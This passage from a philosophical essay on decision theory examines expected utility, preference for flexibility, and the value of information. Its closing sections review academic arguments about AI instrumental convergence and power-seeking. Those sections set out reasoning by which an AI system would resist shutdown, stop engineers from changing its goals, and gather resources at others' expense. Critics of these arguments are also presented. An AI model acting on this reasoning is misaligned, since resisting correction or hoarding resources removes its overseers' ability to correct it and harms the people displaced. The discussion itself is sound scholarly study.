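The numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for her. Each one is the difference a present would make to that retirement if she put it to its best use. For example, she could use the money to hire a cello for a year, worth 7, or to buy a second-hand one, worth 10, so the table has 10.

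To find the expected utility of a present, we multiply each number in its row by the probability of the corresponding end and add the results. According to the standard theory, she should choose the present with the highest total. If the three ends are equally likely, the expected utility of the money is (10 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 5.33, and that of the cello is 12 ÷ 3, or 4, so she should take the money.

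She may think it more likely that she will learn the cello. Let *p* be the probability that she does, and suppose the other two ends remain equally likely. The money then scores 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*)/2 = 7*p* + 3, and the cello scores 12*p*. The cello scores higher when *p* is above 0.6. If *p* is 0.8, for example, the cello scores 9.6 and the money 8.6.

The money is useful for two of her ends and the cello for only one, whatever the probabilities are. So the fact that an all-purpose means serves more ends isn't enough to show that it is the better choice.

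The saver could do a similar sum. Suppose a holiday is worth 5 to him, and the money it costs would be worth 40 if he later found something he badly wanted, but nothing otherwise. He should keep the money if he thinks the chance of finding such a thing is better than one in eight, which he can judge without an exact figure.

### Comparing one end with another

The woman who thinks she will probably learn the cello may have underestimated how much travel would mean to her. If we multiply the numbers for B by ten, the money is worth 60 to her as a traveller and the cello is still worth nothing. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected value of the money is now 14 and that of the cello is 9.6, so she should choose the money, even though she is no more likely to travel than before. Multiplying by three would have been enough to change her choice.

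So she needs both probabilities for her ends and a common scale for comparing them. It is hard to see where that scale could come from. If she takes up travelling, her choices will show which trips she prefers, and if she takes up the cello, they will show which instruments she prefers, but in neither case will they show whether she prefers a given trip to a given instrument.

The usual theory of utility doesn't let us compare utilities across different sets of preferences. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the American statistician Leonard Savage's proof that if a person's preferences are coherent enough, we can work out her probabilities and utilities from them. The probabilities are unique, but we can choose the zero and the unit of the utilities, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If each of her possible retirements comes with its own preferences,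 each has its own utility scale, and Savage's theorem provides no way to convert one scale into another.

She could weight her ends equally by scoring the better present for each end as 1. The money would then score 0.83 for A and 1 for B, while the cello would score 1 and 0. On this scale, the cello wins only if *p* is above about 0.86. If she thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of learning the cello, she should take the cello on the original scale (8.4 to 7.9) and the money on the new one (0.88 to 0.70). In each retirement, she would prefer the same present on either scale, so nothing she did later would show which scale was right.

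Measuring how strongly she would want each outcome can give too much weight to extreme desires. If a cult brainwashed her, she might want a temple more than most of us ever want anything, and then even a small chance of joining the cult would outweigh all her other plans. Measuring how much she would pay for each outcome is also unreliable, because the answer depends on how much money she would have. If she became a traveller and spent most of her savings, she would pay less for everything, but this would hardly show that travel mattered less to her.

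In practice, people imagine the possible futures and ask which they would most regret getting wrong. This gives them a common scale, because each person compares all the ends from a single point of view. But that is their point of view today, before they have any of those ends.

### Kreps on preference for flexibility

Most people never write down a table like the cellist's. Their preferences between sets of options are easier to observe, and the economist David Kreps asked what we can learn from them. He was developing an idea of the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans's discussion paper *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), which appeared in print in 1964, studied what the conference collection *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes as "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences".

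Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate Kreps's approach with dinner. A woman must decide today which menu she will order from on a certain night several months away. We write A ≽ B if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, and A ~ B if she likes them equally. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made roughly these assumptions:

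- She can rank all the menus consistently. For any two menus, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it. If A ⊇ B, then A ≽ B.
- If adding B to A makes no difference, it still makes no difference when A is part of a longer menu. If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every C.

The last assumption is unintuitive at first. Suppose she doesn't care whether a menu of fish and chicken also includes tofu, presumably because she would always want the fish or the chicken at least as much. Then she shouldn't care whether tofu is included when the menu also has steak. A man who enjoys turning down steak in favour of tofu would break this rule, since he values the tofu only when there is steak to refuse.

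Kreps proved that, if the number of dishes is finite, a person's ranking satisfies these assumptions exactly when we can represent it by a formula:

V(A) = Σₛ max{u(x, s) : x ∈ A}

Here *s* stands for a taste she might have on the night, and u(x, s) is a number for how good dish *x* would be if she had that taste. For each taste, we find the best dish on the menu, then add up the scores of those best dishes. She prefers the menu with the higher total. Suppose there are two tastes, and fish scores 4 for the first and 1 for the second, while steak scores 1 and 3. Fish alone is worth 5 and steak alone is worth 4. A menu with both is worth 7, because she can have whichever she turns out to want.

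If a diner already knew which dish she would want, a menu with both dishes would be no better for her than a menu with only that one. So if she prefers having both to having either alone, this suggests that she is unsure what she will want. Nehring (1999) extended this approach to gambles in which the prize is a set of options. This is closer to the position of a saver, who doesn't know how much his money will buy.

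The formula also explains why the variety of our options seems to matter more than the number. A new option adds to the total only if it would be better than every other option for at least one taste, so a five-hundredth can of Coke adds nothing. Garnett quotes the philosopher Lawrence Crocker's remark that someone who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop. If we care about what the options are for, we could say this is because neither baseball position would satisfy the tastes that would make a person want to be a poet. If there are only ten tastes she might have, ten well-chosen options are worth as much to her as ten thousand.

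### What the tastes in the formula mean

Kreps's theorem shows only that the person chooses *as if* the list of tastes were a list of ends she had in mind.

For one thing, different lists can fit the same choices. Dekel and colleagues consider a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one when there are three dishes in all. She might have three possible tastes, with each dish scoring 2 for one of them and 1 for the other two. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6. Or, for each taste, one dish might score 2, another 1 and the last 0, with each dish getting each score once. The menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6, so she still prefers the longer ones. We can't tell from her choice of menus which list is right, even though on the first she would always be indifferent between two of the dishes when the night came, and on the second she never would be.

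Such a person might also be sure what she will order and just like long menus. Her ranking would be the same, so the formula would represent her as uncertain about her tastes even though she never was. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from such choices whether the saver values his money as a means. If he has come to love having choices for its own sake, as Mill thought people come to love money, we may still be able to represent him as keeping his options open.

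The formula doesn't contain separate probabilities either. A taste may count for a lot because it is likely or because it would matter a great deal. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 60 adds 6 to the total, and so does a six-in-ten chance of something worth 10. We can treat the tastes as equally likely, but the person's choices are also consistent with other probabilities.

Dekel and colleagues solved part of this problem by letting menus include lotteries, such as a coin toss between steak and tofu. If we assume that the diner will maximize expected utility on the night, her choices between such menus reveal the tastes she acts as if she might have. In the example of the longer menus, adding a particular coin toss to one menu leaves its value unchanged under the first list of tastes but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. We could therefore find out which list fits her by asking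 whether she wants the coin toss on that menu.

To separate how likely a taste is from how important it is, we need to know what a person chooses later. Ahn and Sarver combine people's choices of menus with their later choices from them, and show that this can identify both the probabilities of the tastes and how much is at stake in each. If a woman orders tofu one night in ten, we have some idea how often she wants it, and what she would give up in advance to keep it on the menu suggests how much she minds going without. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (2010) gets a similar result from a model in which people choose repeatedly. We can't estimate the saver's probabilities by counting how often he spends his old age sailing, because he will have only one old age.

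Still, the formula suits the saver in one respect, because Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who know that they have overlooked something but can't say what. He could not have listed every use for his money in advance, but he could have expected that something he hadn't thought of would be worth having. On this interpretation, he foresees how much various things might matter to him without foreseeing what they are. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether people really foresee this or only behave as if they did.

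### Finding out before choosing

If the woman with the choice of presents could learn, before she answered the firm, how she will spend her retirement, she would take the cello if the answer was A and the money if it was B. If it was C, her choice wouldn't matter. With equal probabilities, her expected utility would be (12 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3, or 6. She can get only 5.33 by choosing now, so finding out first is worth 0.67 to her.

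The British mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell notes that Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931. If *a* stands for the options, *h* for the facts that matter and *e* for the possible answers, Good's result is:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h)

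On the left, she hears the answer before she chooses, while on the right she has to make the same choice whatever the answer is. She can't expect to do worse on the left, because she can still choose what she would have chosen without hearing the answer. She gains nothing from hearing it if the same option would be best whatever she heard. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. If the American government wants to maximise total income after tax, it will do at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that suits it best as by imposing one regime on all fifty.

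Keeping one's options open is worth something for the same reason. In Kreps's formula, the "max" comes after the Σ because the woman picks her dish once she knows her taste. If she had to order months ahead, the "max" would come before the Σ, and the total could be no higher. This is a difference of scope, like that between wanting a particular sloop and wanting some sloop or other. As Simmel observed, the money the saver keeps lets him choose later. This is worth most to someone who will know more by then.

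Good's theorem assumes that getting the information requires no sacrifice, whether of money, time or other opportunities, and does not affect anything that determines how well the options turn out. It also assumes that the person maximises expected utility and revises her probabilities in the standard way, so that her new probability for something is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence was true. She must also expect in advance that she will do both.

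Learning what one wants usually takes time or other resources. The banker who would have loved to play football found out too late to play. Trying to find out can also change what one wants. If the history student works in a hospital for a summer to see whether she would like to be a doctor, the work may make her want to be one. Good's theorem doesn't apply in that case, because she would have changed the facts as well as learned about them.

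Good's result may not apply to people with imprecise beliefs or desires either. Someone who can say only that her chance of travelling is between a tenth and a half has no single number to put in the formula. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't carry over to such imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible theories of how people who have them should decide. Most people's beliefs about what they will want in thirty years are surely imprecise.

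Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for precise people, because of what they can learn by looking. They imagine a clock with sixty positions, one hand and no markings. At a glance, you can place the hand only to within one position on either side. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that the hand is at an odd number or a bet that it is at an even number, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Before looking, you should buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because odd numbers have even neighbours and vice versa. You know this in advance, so you should refuse to look, even if looking is free.

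One might object that you could work out where the hand is, since only a hand at 53 would leave you with exactly those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow reply that you can't tell exactly which possibilities your glance has ruled out. Philosophers dispute this account of perception, but something similar might be true of self-knowledge. Someone imagining whether she would enjoy a year abroad can probably get it roughly right without knowing exactly how rough her judgement is.

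### Dominance and trade-offs

Good's theorem compares a choice with the same choice plus some information, and Kreps's second assumption compares a menu with the same menu plus some dishes. In both cases, the person gets something extra and gives up nothing. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in at least one case. If the saver is offered either £600 or £500 with no conditions, he can see that he should take the £600 without knowing what he will spend it on.

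A trade-off is a choice in which a person gives up one thing to get another. Suppose sets A and B each contain one option that the other lacks. Someone who will want only A's unique option should choose A, and someone who will want only B's should choose B. If we know nothing about the person's ends, we can't recommend either set. This holds even if A contains a thousand options that B lacks and B contains only one. Tarsney reaches a similar limit in predicting what agents with unknown goals will do, and he remarks that most choices, if not all, involve trade-offs.

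Even if we know nothing about a person's ends, treating them all as equally likely is an assumption about them, and the result depends on how we count them. Someone might use this assumption to argue that a thousand options are more likely than one to include what she wants. But suppose the woman choosing her leaving present counts playing sonatas, playing quartets, joining an orchestra and teaching children as four different ends, each with the same numbers as A. She now has six ends, and if they are equally likely, the cello scores higher than the money, by 8 to 7.67. The money scored higher when she had three ends, although she has learned nothing new about herself.

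To justify saving his money instead of spending a week in Wales with a friend, a person needs at least a rough idea of how likely he is to want something else more than he wanted the trip, and how much more. People often say that money is worth having because it will be useful whatever we turn out to want. That is a good reason to pick up a banknote in the street, but it doesn't show that he should have saved, because his savings can't buy that week back.

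### When more options are worse

Even dominance has exceptions, because a person might prefer a smaller set of options. Dekel and colleagues give three reasons for such a preference, and each can apply to money.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied people who face temptation. A woman on a diet may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and cake, either because she might order the cake or because resisting it would be unpleasant. Suppose the salad scores 5 for her health and 0 for her craving, while the cake scores 1 and 3. If we subtract the strongest craving on each menu from the salad's health score, because that craving measures how hard the menu will be to resist, the salad alone is worth 5 − 0 = 5 and the longer menu is worth 5 − 3 = 2. A gambler who leaves his bank card at home when he goes to the races makes the same sort of choice.

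Having more options can also make choosing harder. An employee whose pension scheme offers four funds may compare them in an evening. With four hundred, she might spend a month comparing them or give up and pick one at random. Even to narrow the list to four, she would have to decide which four to keep.

Other people may also react to the options one has. In 1991, Italy passed a law that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay a ransom. A family whose son has already been kidnapped would probably want access to its money. But before any kidnapping, the family might be safer if everyone knew it couldn't pay. Similarly, the saver may get a better price from a builder who doesn't know how much he has in the bank.

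A defender of dominance could say that these people don't have the same options plus some extra ones. Eating a salad after refusing cake is different from eating a salad when there is no cake, so the longer menu doesn't contain everything the shorter one did. This saves the principle but makes it much harder to use. Before we could say that more money is never worse, we would have to check that having it wouldn't change what anything else was like. We can do that for a banknote in the street, but it is harder for a fortune.

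### Whether the calculation assumes a present concern

The cellist's calculation shows clearly what it means for her to value the money for whichever end she turns out to have. She can give the money a definite value today without first picking an end. But the calculation starts with numbers for how much each end counts, and philosophers disagree about those numbers.

Suppose the history student thinks she has a three-in-ten chance of wanting to be a doctor at twenty-eight. If she does, her savings would be worth 20 by the standards she would have then. Spending them on concerts is worth 2 to her now, and we can ignore other uses of the money. A defender of Nagel could multiply 20 by 0.3, get 6, and conclude that she should save. Williams would want to know how much she cares now about what happens to her then. If she cares only a tenth as much as she will at twenty-eight, the savings are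 worth 0.6 and she should go to the concerts. Raz would ask how worthwhile a medical career is and how much the money would help. They could all use the same formula, so using it doesn't show which of them is right.

Kreps's assumptions also don't require a student to care about her future. They rule out thinking that a longer menu is worse, but they allow her to think that all menus are equally good. Her ranking is then consistent, a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one, and adding a dish never makes a difference. Every number in her formula can then be zero. The student who is completely indifferent to her later projects therefore satisfies all of Kreps's assumptions, and she has no preference for flexibility that could lead her to save.

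Kreps's second assumption, that extra options are never worse, in effect rules out taking sides against one's later tastes, which sometimes seems quite sensible. If the student thought that a cult might brainwash her, she could reasonably want less money available to her at twenty-eight, because if brainwashed she would spend it on the temple. For that future, she would prefer a locked account, as the woman on a diet would prefer a short menu. But a locked account would be a nuisance if she wanted to be a doctor instead. She can estimate how likely each of these wants is, but she still has to decide which of them she is willing to pay for.

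## What follows for AI agents that gather resources

The bank clerk could predict, without knowing about her boat, that his customer would welcome a higher interest rate. Some philosophers and computer scientists similarly predict that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all try to get money, energy, computers and other all-purpose means. Some of them also worry about what would happen to the people who are using those things now.

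The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that several things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

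He also thinks that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine far cleverer than we are might have no final goal except to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom argues that, with good enough technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, so a machine might keep gathering them even if it had enough computers to run on and no social status to gain. It could use them to think faster, make back-up copies or build defences. Gathering them would also take little effort, because a single launch of a spacecraft that could copy itself might eventually be enough to reach much of the universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to work out better ways of arranging it. But Bostrom allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without such technology,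 or for one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

A machine that calculates pi knows what its computers are for, as the customer knows what her boat is for, so the particular reading is true of it. Another machine may want the same computers to count sand. The two will then compete for computers, but each wants them for a goal it already has. Only the person watching them doesn't know what those goals are. So even if Bostrom is right, his machines are not like the saver, who values a means before he knows the end.

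The observer can still use the sum Σ *pᵢvᵢ*, but the result may not be what the resource is worth to anyone. Suppose she thinks a machine is equally likely to want digits of pi or one short poem. Another thousand computers would be worth 100 to it if it wanted pi and nothing if it wanted the poem. Her total is 50, but the machine values the computers at either 100 or nothing.

### Tarsney's senses of having more power

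Tarsney turned this sort of prediction into theorems. The agent in his model moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy it can follow from a given point gives it a lottery, which is a list of the outcomes and their probabilities. It takes the branch from which it can reach the lottery with the highest expected utility.

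A random process picks the agent's utility function. The process is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability. Every sort of utility function has some chance of being picked, except one that values all outcomes equally, because an agent with that function would have no final goals.

Suppose that this random agent has to choose between two branches, and that we have ranked one above the other. Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for the ranking:

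- It is **weakly** convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower.
- It is **strictly** convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher branch.
- It is **absolutely** convergent if the agent chooses the higher branch with probability 1.

These have to hold for every random process that meets his conditions. Whether power is convergent then depends on what it means for one branch, X, to give an agent more power than another, Y.

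On the simplest definition, *inclusion*, X gives more power if it offers every lottery that Y does and some others too. Suppose that Y leads to paperclips for certain, while X lets the machine choose between paperclips and stamps. A machine that prefers stamps will take X. One that prefers paperclips can get them either way, and Tarsney has it choose at random. Leaving ties aside, half of all random agents prefer stamps, so three quarters of them will take X. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. (If we also count branches that offer exactly the same lotteries, it is weakly convergent.)

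A more demanding definition of power is *interiority*. X gives more power than Y if, for each lottery in Y, X offers that lottery and every lottery close to it. Suppose Y gives the machine equal chances of paperclips, stamps and buttons, while X lets it move up to ten percentage points of probability from any one of these to any other. Whichever of the three it likes best, it can do better with X. Proposition 2 is that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. An agent would even run a small risk of something bad to get it.

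Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can give an agent more power in the sense of interiority, but he admits that supposing they help with every end takes quite a bit of idealisation. Money would not help a friar whose rule forbids him to touch it, for example.

*Permuted inclusion* drops the requirement that X offer the same lotteries as Y. It is enough for X to offer them after we have swapped some of the outcomes around. For example, if Y leads to paperclips and X offers a choice of stamps or buttons, then swapping paperclips with stamps turns Y's only lottery into one of X's. A random agent will take X about two times in three, since its favourite is equally likely to be any of the three. But Tarsney has a counterexample to the idea that this always happens. With names for the outcomes, it looks like this:

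| | Paperclips | Stamps | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X, if it picks one lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X, if it picks the other | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap paperclips and stamps in Y, it becomes one of the lotteries in X, so X gives more power. But the chance of buttons is the same in every lottery, so a machine that prefers paperclips to stamps will take Y and one that prefers stamps will take X. These preferences are equally likely, so a machine is as likely to take Y as X. Power in this sense is therefore only weakly convergent (Proposition 3). Tarsney can restore strict convergence by requiring that X also offer every lottery close to the swapped ones.

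These results about swapping go further than dominance because they rank branches that have no outcome in common. To do this they rely on the symmetry condition, which depends on how we list the outcomes. If the observer had counted stamps and buttons as a single outcome, "other stationery", she would have expected half of all random agents to choose X rather than two thirds.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking that covers every pair of branches can be convergent in the way he wants. Suppose there are ten outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get equal chances of the rest. On the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the first branch, where it can rule out the one it hates. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second,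 which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome rather than 1/9. Unless we know which sort of agent is more common, we can't rank the two branches by power in a way that predicts which one agents will choose.

This problem matters less if an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in Tarsney's model would find that tempting unless they were already doing very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. If machines have rivals, as people do, seeking power is risky and may rule out things they want, such as a quiet life. In that case, Tarsney thinks the theorems may be of little use for predicting what machines will do.

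### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts with random desires but finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, that she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can't learn how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act as the other, whichever two acts we compare.

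This seems to contradict Tarsney, whose random agent is certain to choose more power in the sense of interiority. Tarsney and Gallow disagree about what counts as an outcome. In Tarsney's model, a machine that accepts extra resources can still reach every outcome it could have reached without them. Gallow thinks real choices are different, because a world in which Sia took the money differs from one in which she refused it, and she might care about the difference. If we don't know what she desires, we can't assume she cares only about what the money buys.

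With more than two options, Sia does have some biases. In one of Gallow's cases, she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. Suppose there are ten prizes and we have no reason to think she prefers any one of them. Today's prize will be her favourite in one case in ten, so, other things being equal, she will wait in the other nine. Gallow concludes that she is biased towards choices that allow for more choices later.

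Gallow shows that this need not be a reason to seek power or stay alive. In his example, Sia can stop the game and certainly live, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only playing can lead to further choices, so a Sia with random desires who plans all her moves in advance is much more likely to play at the start than to stop.

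He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act could lead to worlds she loves and worlds she hates, whose values tend to average out, so an act with a predictable result is more likely to be either the best or the worst of her options. But it isn't obvious that gathering resources leaves less to chance, and improving her own intelligence may leave more, since she can't tell in advance what she would do with it.

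A bias is also much weaker than a guarantee. When Sia has three options, Gallow proves that she has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing each, so none can have more than an even chance. He compares her to someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both are still very unlikely.

Gallow's assumptions seem to leave out what makes resources useful for most goals we can describe. In his model, learning that Sia loves a world with a billion paperclips gives us no reason to expect her to like a world with a billion and one. We could hardly say that an agent with desires like that wants paperclips. Machines that people build to do something useful will probably have more orderly desires, and extra resources would help with many of those. But this is an assumption about which goals machines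 will have, and Gallow's main point is that we need to make assumptions of this kind.

Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to what an agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. One possible reply is that a superintelligent machine might be able to make a fortune in an afternoon. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the machine's desires. But greater ability can reduce the time and energy a task takes, and using these is a drawback for any machine that has another use for them. Gallow is right that the task might involve something else the machine doesn't want.

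### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved some of the best-known theorems on this subject in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would get by following the best plan from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. γ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The cellist's calculation had the same form.

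Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either shut itself down for ever or enter a room where it can move between two states. They consider every way of reassigning the agent's rewards to different states, and find that entering the room is the best choice in at least as many cases as shutting down. They suggest that agents would therefore tend to stop us from switching them off, and conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

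David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes several objections to theorems of this kind. A proof that an agent tends to keep its options open or avoid shutdown does not show that it would seek enough power to overthrow humanity. The theorems also assume little about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know what will happen when designers use some judgement. Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat machines as wise enough to defeat us but model them with simple reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which psychologists think explains only part of human thought.

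Thorstad also objects that the agents have little moral understanding or motivation. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks we can't assume that a superintelligent one would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong. Bostrom could accept this and reply that a machine may understand our moral judgements without caring about them. Thorstad says this claim also needs an argument, which the theorems don't supply.

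In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad develops the objection about counting with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of states in which the machine does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, and Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the machine will tend to go there. It would follow that we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

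The obvious reply is that no sensible machine would value a thousand ways of counting sheep as a thousand separate outcomes. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it also undermines the shutdown argument, which depended on there being only one way to be switched off and many ways to stay on. The cellist faced the same difficulty when she split one retirement into four.

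He also doubts that we learn much about an agent by reassigning its values. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime will be his best option under most reassignments of his values, but he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing made it very unlikely that he would have those other values. A machine's training could do the same, but Turner's model doesn't include training, so we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

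### More resources rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis without using random goals. He agrees that we have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of our goals, but he thinks Bostrom needs an account of what promoting a goal is.

A natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Sharadin describes a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing is the only way for Artie to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. After finding problems with other standards of comparison, Sharadin concludes that promotion always involves a contrast between two acts. Writing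 pr(G | φ) for the probability of achieving goal G if the agent does φ, we can put it like this:

Doing φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

Almost any agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it gathers an enormous amount of resources rather than none. But this is dangerous only if the agent has no other choice, and Sharadin suggests we could make sure that machines always have a moderate amount available. A reason to gather an enormous amount *rather than a moderate one* would be much more worrying, but he denies that nearly all goals provide such a reason. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars will help him no more than one dollar.

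Bostrom had considered a similar case, in which a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to count them again and again. Each count would make success very slightly more likely, so in Sharadin's sense it would promote the goal. This holds only if the machine has nothing better to do and loses nothing that matters by recounting. Sharadin's example doesn't meet these conditions because it includes a deadline, and he would have to put off buying the gum while he made his million.

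So the thesis is more plausible for goals without a deadline or a limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and for machines that will do anything to be slightly more certain of success. A machine that stopped when success was likely enough would have much less reason to gather resources. Sharadin also suspects that any reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources is very weak.

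In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that power could be useful to many agents without their pursuing it. To support fears of a catastrophe, he thinks, we also have to show that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

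A machine might care about such things too, but unless we have some reason to expect that, the fact that Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank is little comfort. Tarsney remarks that even a fifty-fifty chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He also notes that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all of them will agree to anything, each has complete control over the toppings. They would compete only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

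### When the machine is unsure of its own goals

The machines discussed so far all knew what ends they were pursuing. Suppose instead that a machine's only final goal is to do whatever its owner would want, and she has gone away for a year without leaving instructions. When she returns, she may want a new roof, a school for the village or simply some company. The machine can value money for the sake of whatever she turns out to want, as the caretaker got the office ready for whoever became mayor. The general reading is then true of this machine, and the probabilities in the sum are the machine's own.

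Being unsure what she wants could make this machine seek more money than it would if it knew that she only wanted company. It could also make the machine more cautious, because she might be horrified if it bought up the village's electricity supply, and having the electricity would then work against its goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi has no reason to avoid angering her unless her anger would interfere with its calculations. The unsure machine also has a reason to telephone her, which may take far fewer resources than preparing for everything she might say.

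A machine that expects its goals to change has less reason to save resources for later. Suppose its goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it has enough electricity to calculate a million of them today. If it sells the electricity and invests the money, it will be able to calculate three million next month. But its engineers may replace its goal with counting sand before then. Judged by its present goal, investing is worth three million digits multiplied by the probability that it will still have that goal next month. If that probability is less than one in three, it should do the calculation today.

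This machine has less reason to save because it expects its goals to change. It would have more reason only if it cared now about its later goals, or if Nagel was right that the reasons it will have later already count. In either case, it should also prefer money to equipment that is useful only for calculating pi. Tarsney's theorems don't settle the matter because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

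Bostrom thinks the machine would usually try to stop the engineers. If it still wants to calculate pi, it will calculate more digits, so keeping its goal is a means to achieving it. Gallow finds some support for this even when desires are random. In one of his cases, Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will lead her to choose *a*. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three results, there is a two-in-three chance that she can get her favourite only by keeping her desires.

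Bostrom allows for cases in which an agent would change its final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might also want to become a different sort of agent, as some people decide to have a child partly because they want to care about someone for that person's own sake.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) challenges the idea that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to finish a map by Friday, and on Wednesday it lets its engineers replace that goal with another. On Friday there is no map, but the machine no longer wants one. If agents are irrational only when they fail to take the means to a goal they still have, the machine has done nothing irrational.

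One could answer that the machine made its mistake on Wednesday, when it still wanted the map and knew that the map would never exist unless it went on wanting it. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means. But the ordinary requirement is to intend such means or give up the end, and the machine gave up the end. If people can satisfy the requirement by giving up an end that has come to require too much, it is hard to see why a machine can't.

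Whether the argument about timing succeeds seems to depend on what the machine wanted. Some goals are conditional on our still having them. A woman who plans to eat at eight because she expects to be hungry loses nothing if her appetite disappears, so she has no reason to protect it. Other goals are unconditional. If she wants her children to be safe, she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, because they would be less safe if she took it. Likewise, if the machine wanted there to be a map on Friday, whether or not it still cared by then, giving up the goal was a way of ensuring there wouldn't be one. So the argument succeeds at most for conditional goals.

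Even if the argument succeeded for every goal, it wouldn't give a machine more reason to want all-purpose means. A machine that is free to drop its goal is also free to stop gathering resources for it. It would have a reason to continue only if it had some interest in what it will want next.

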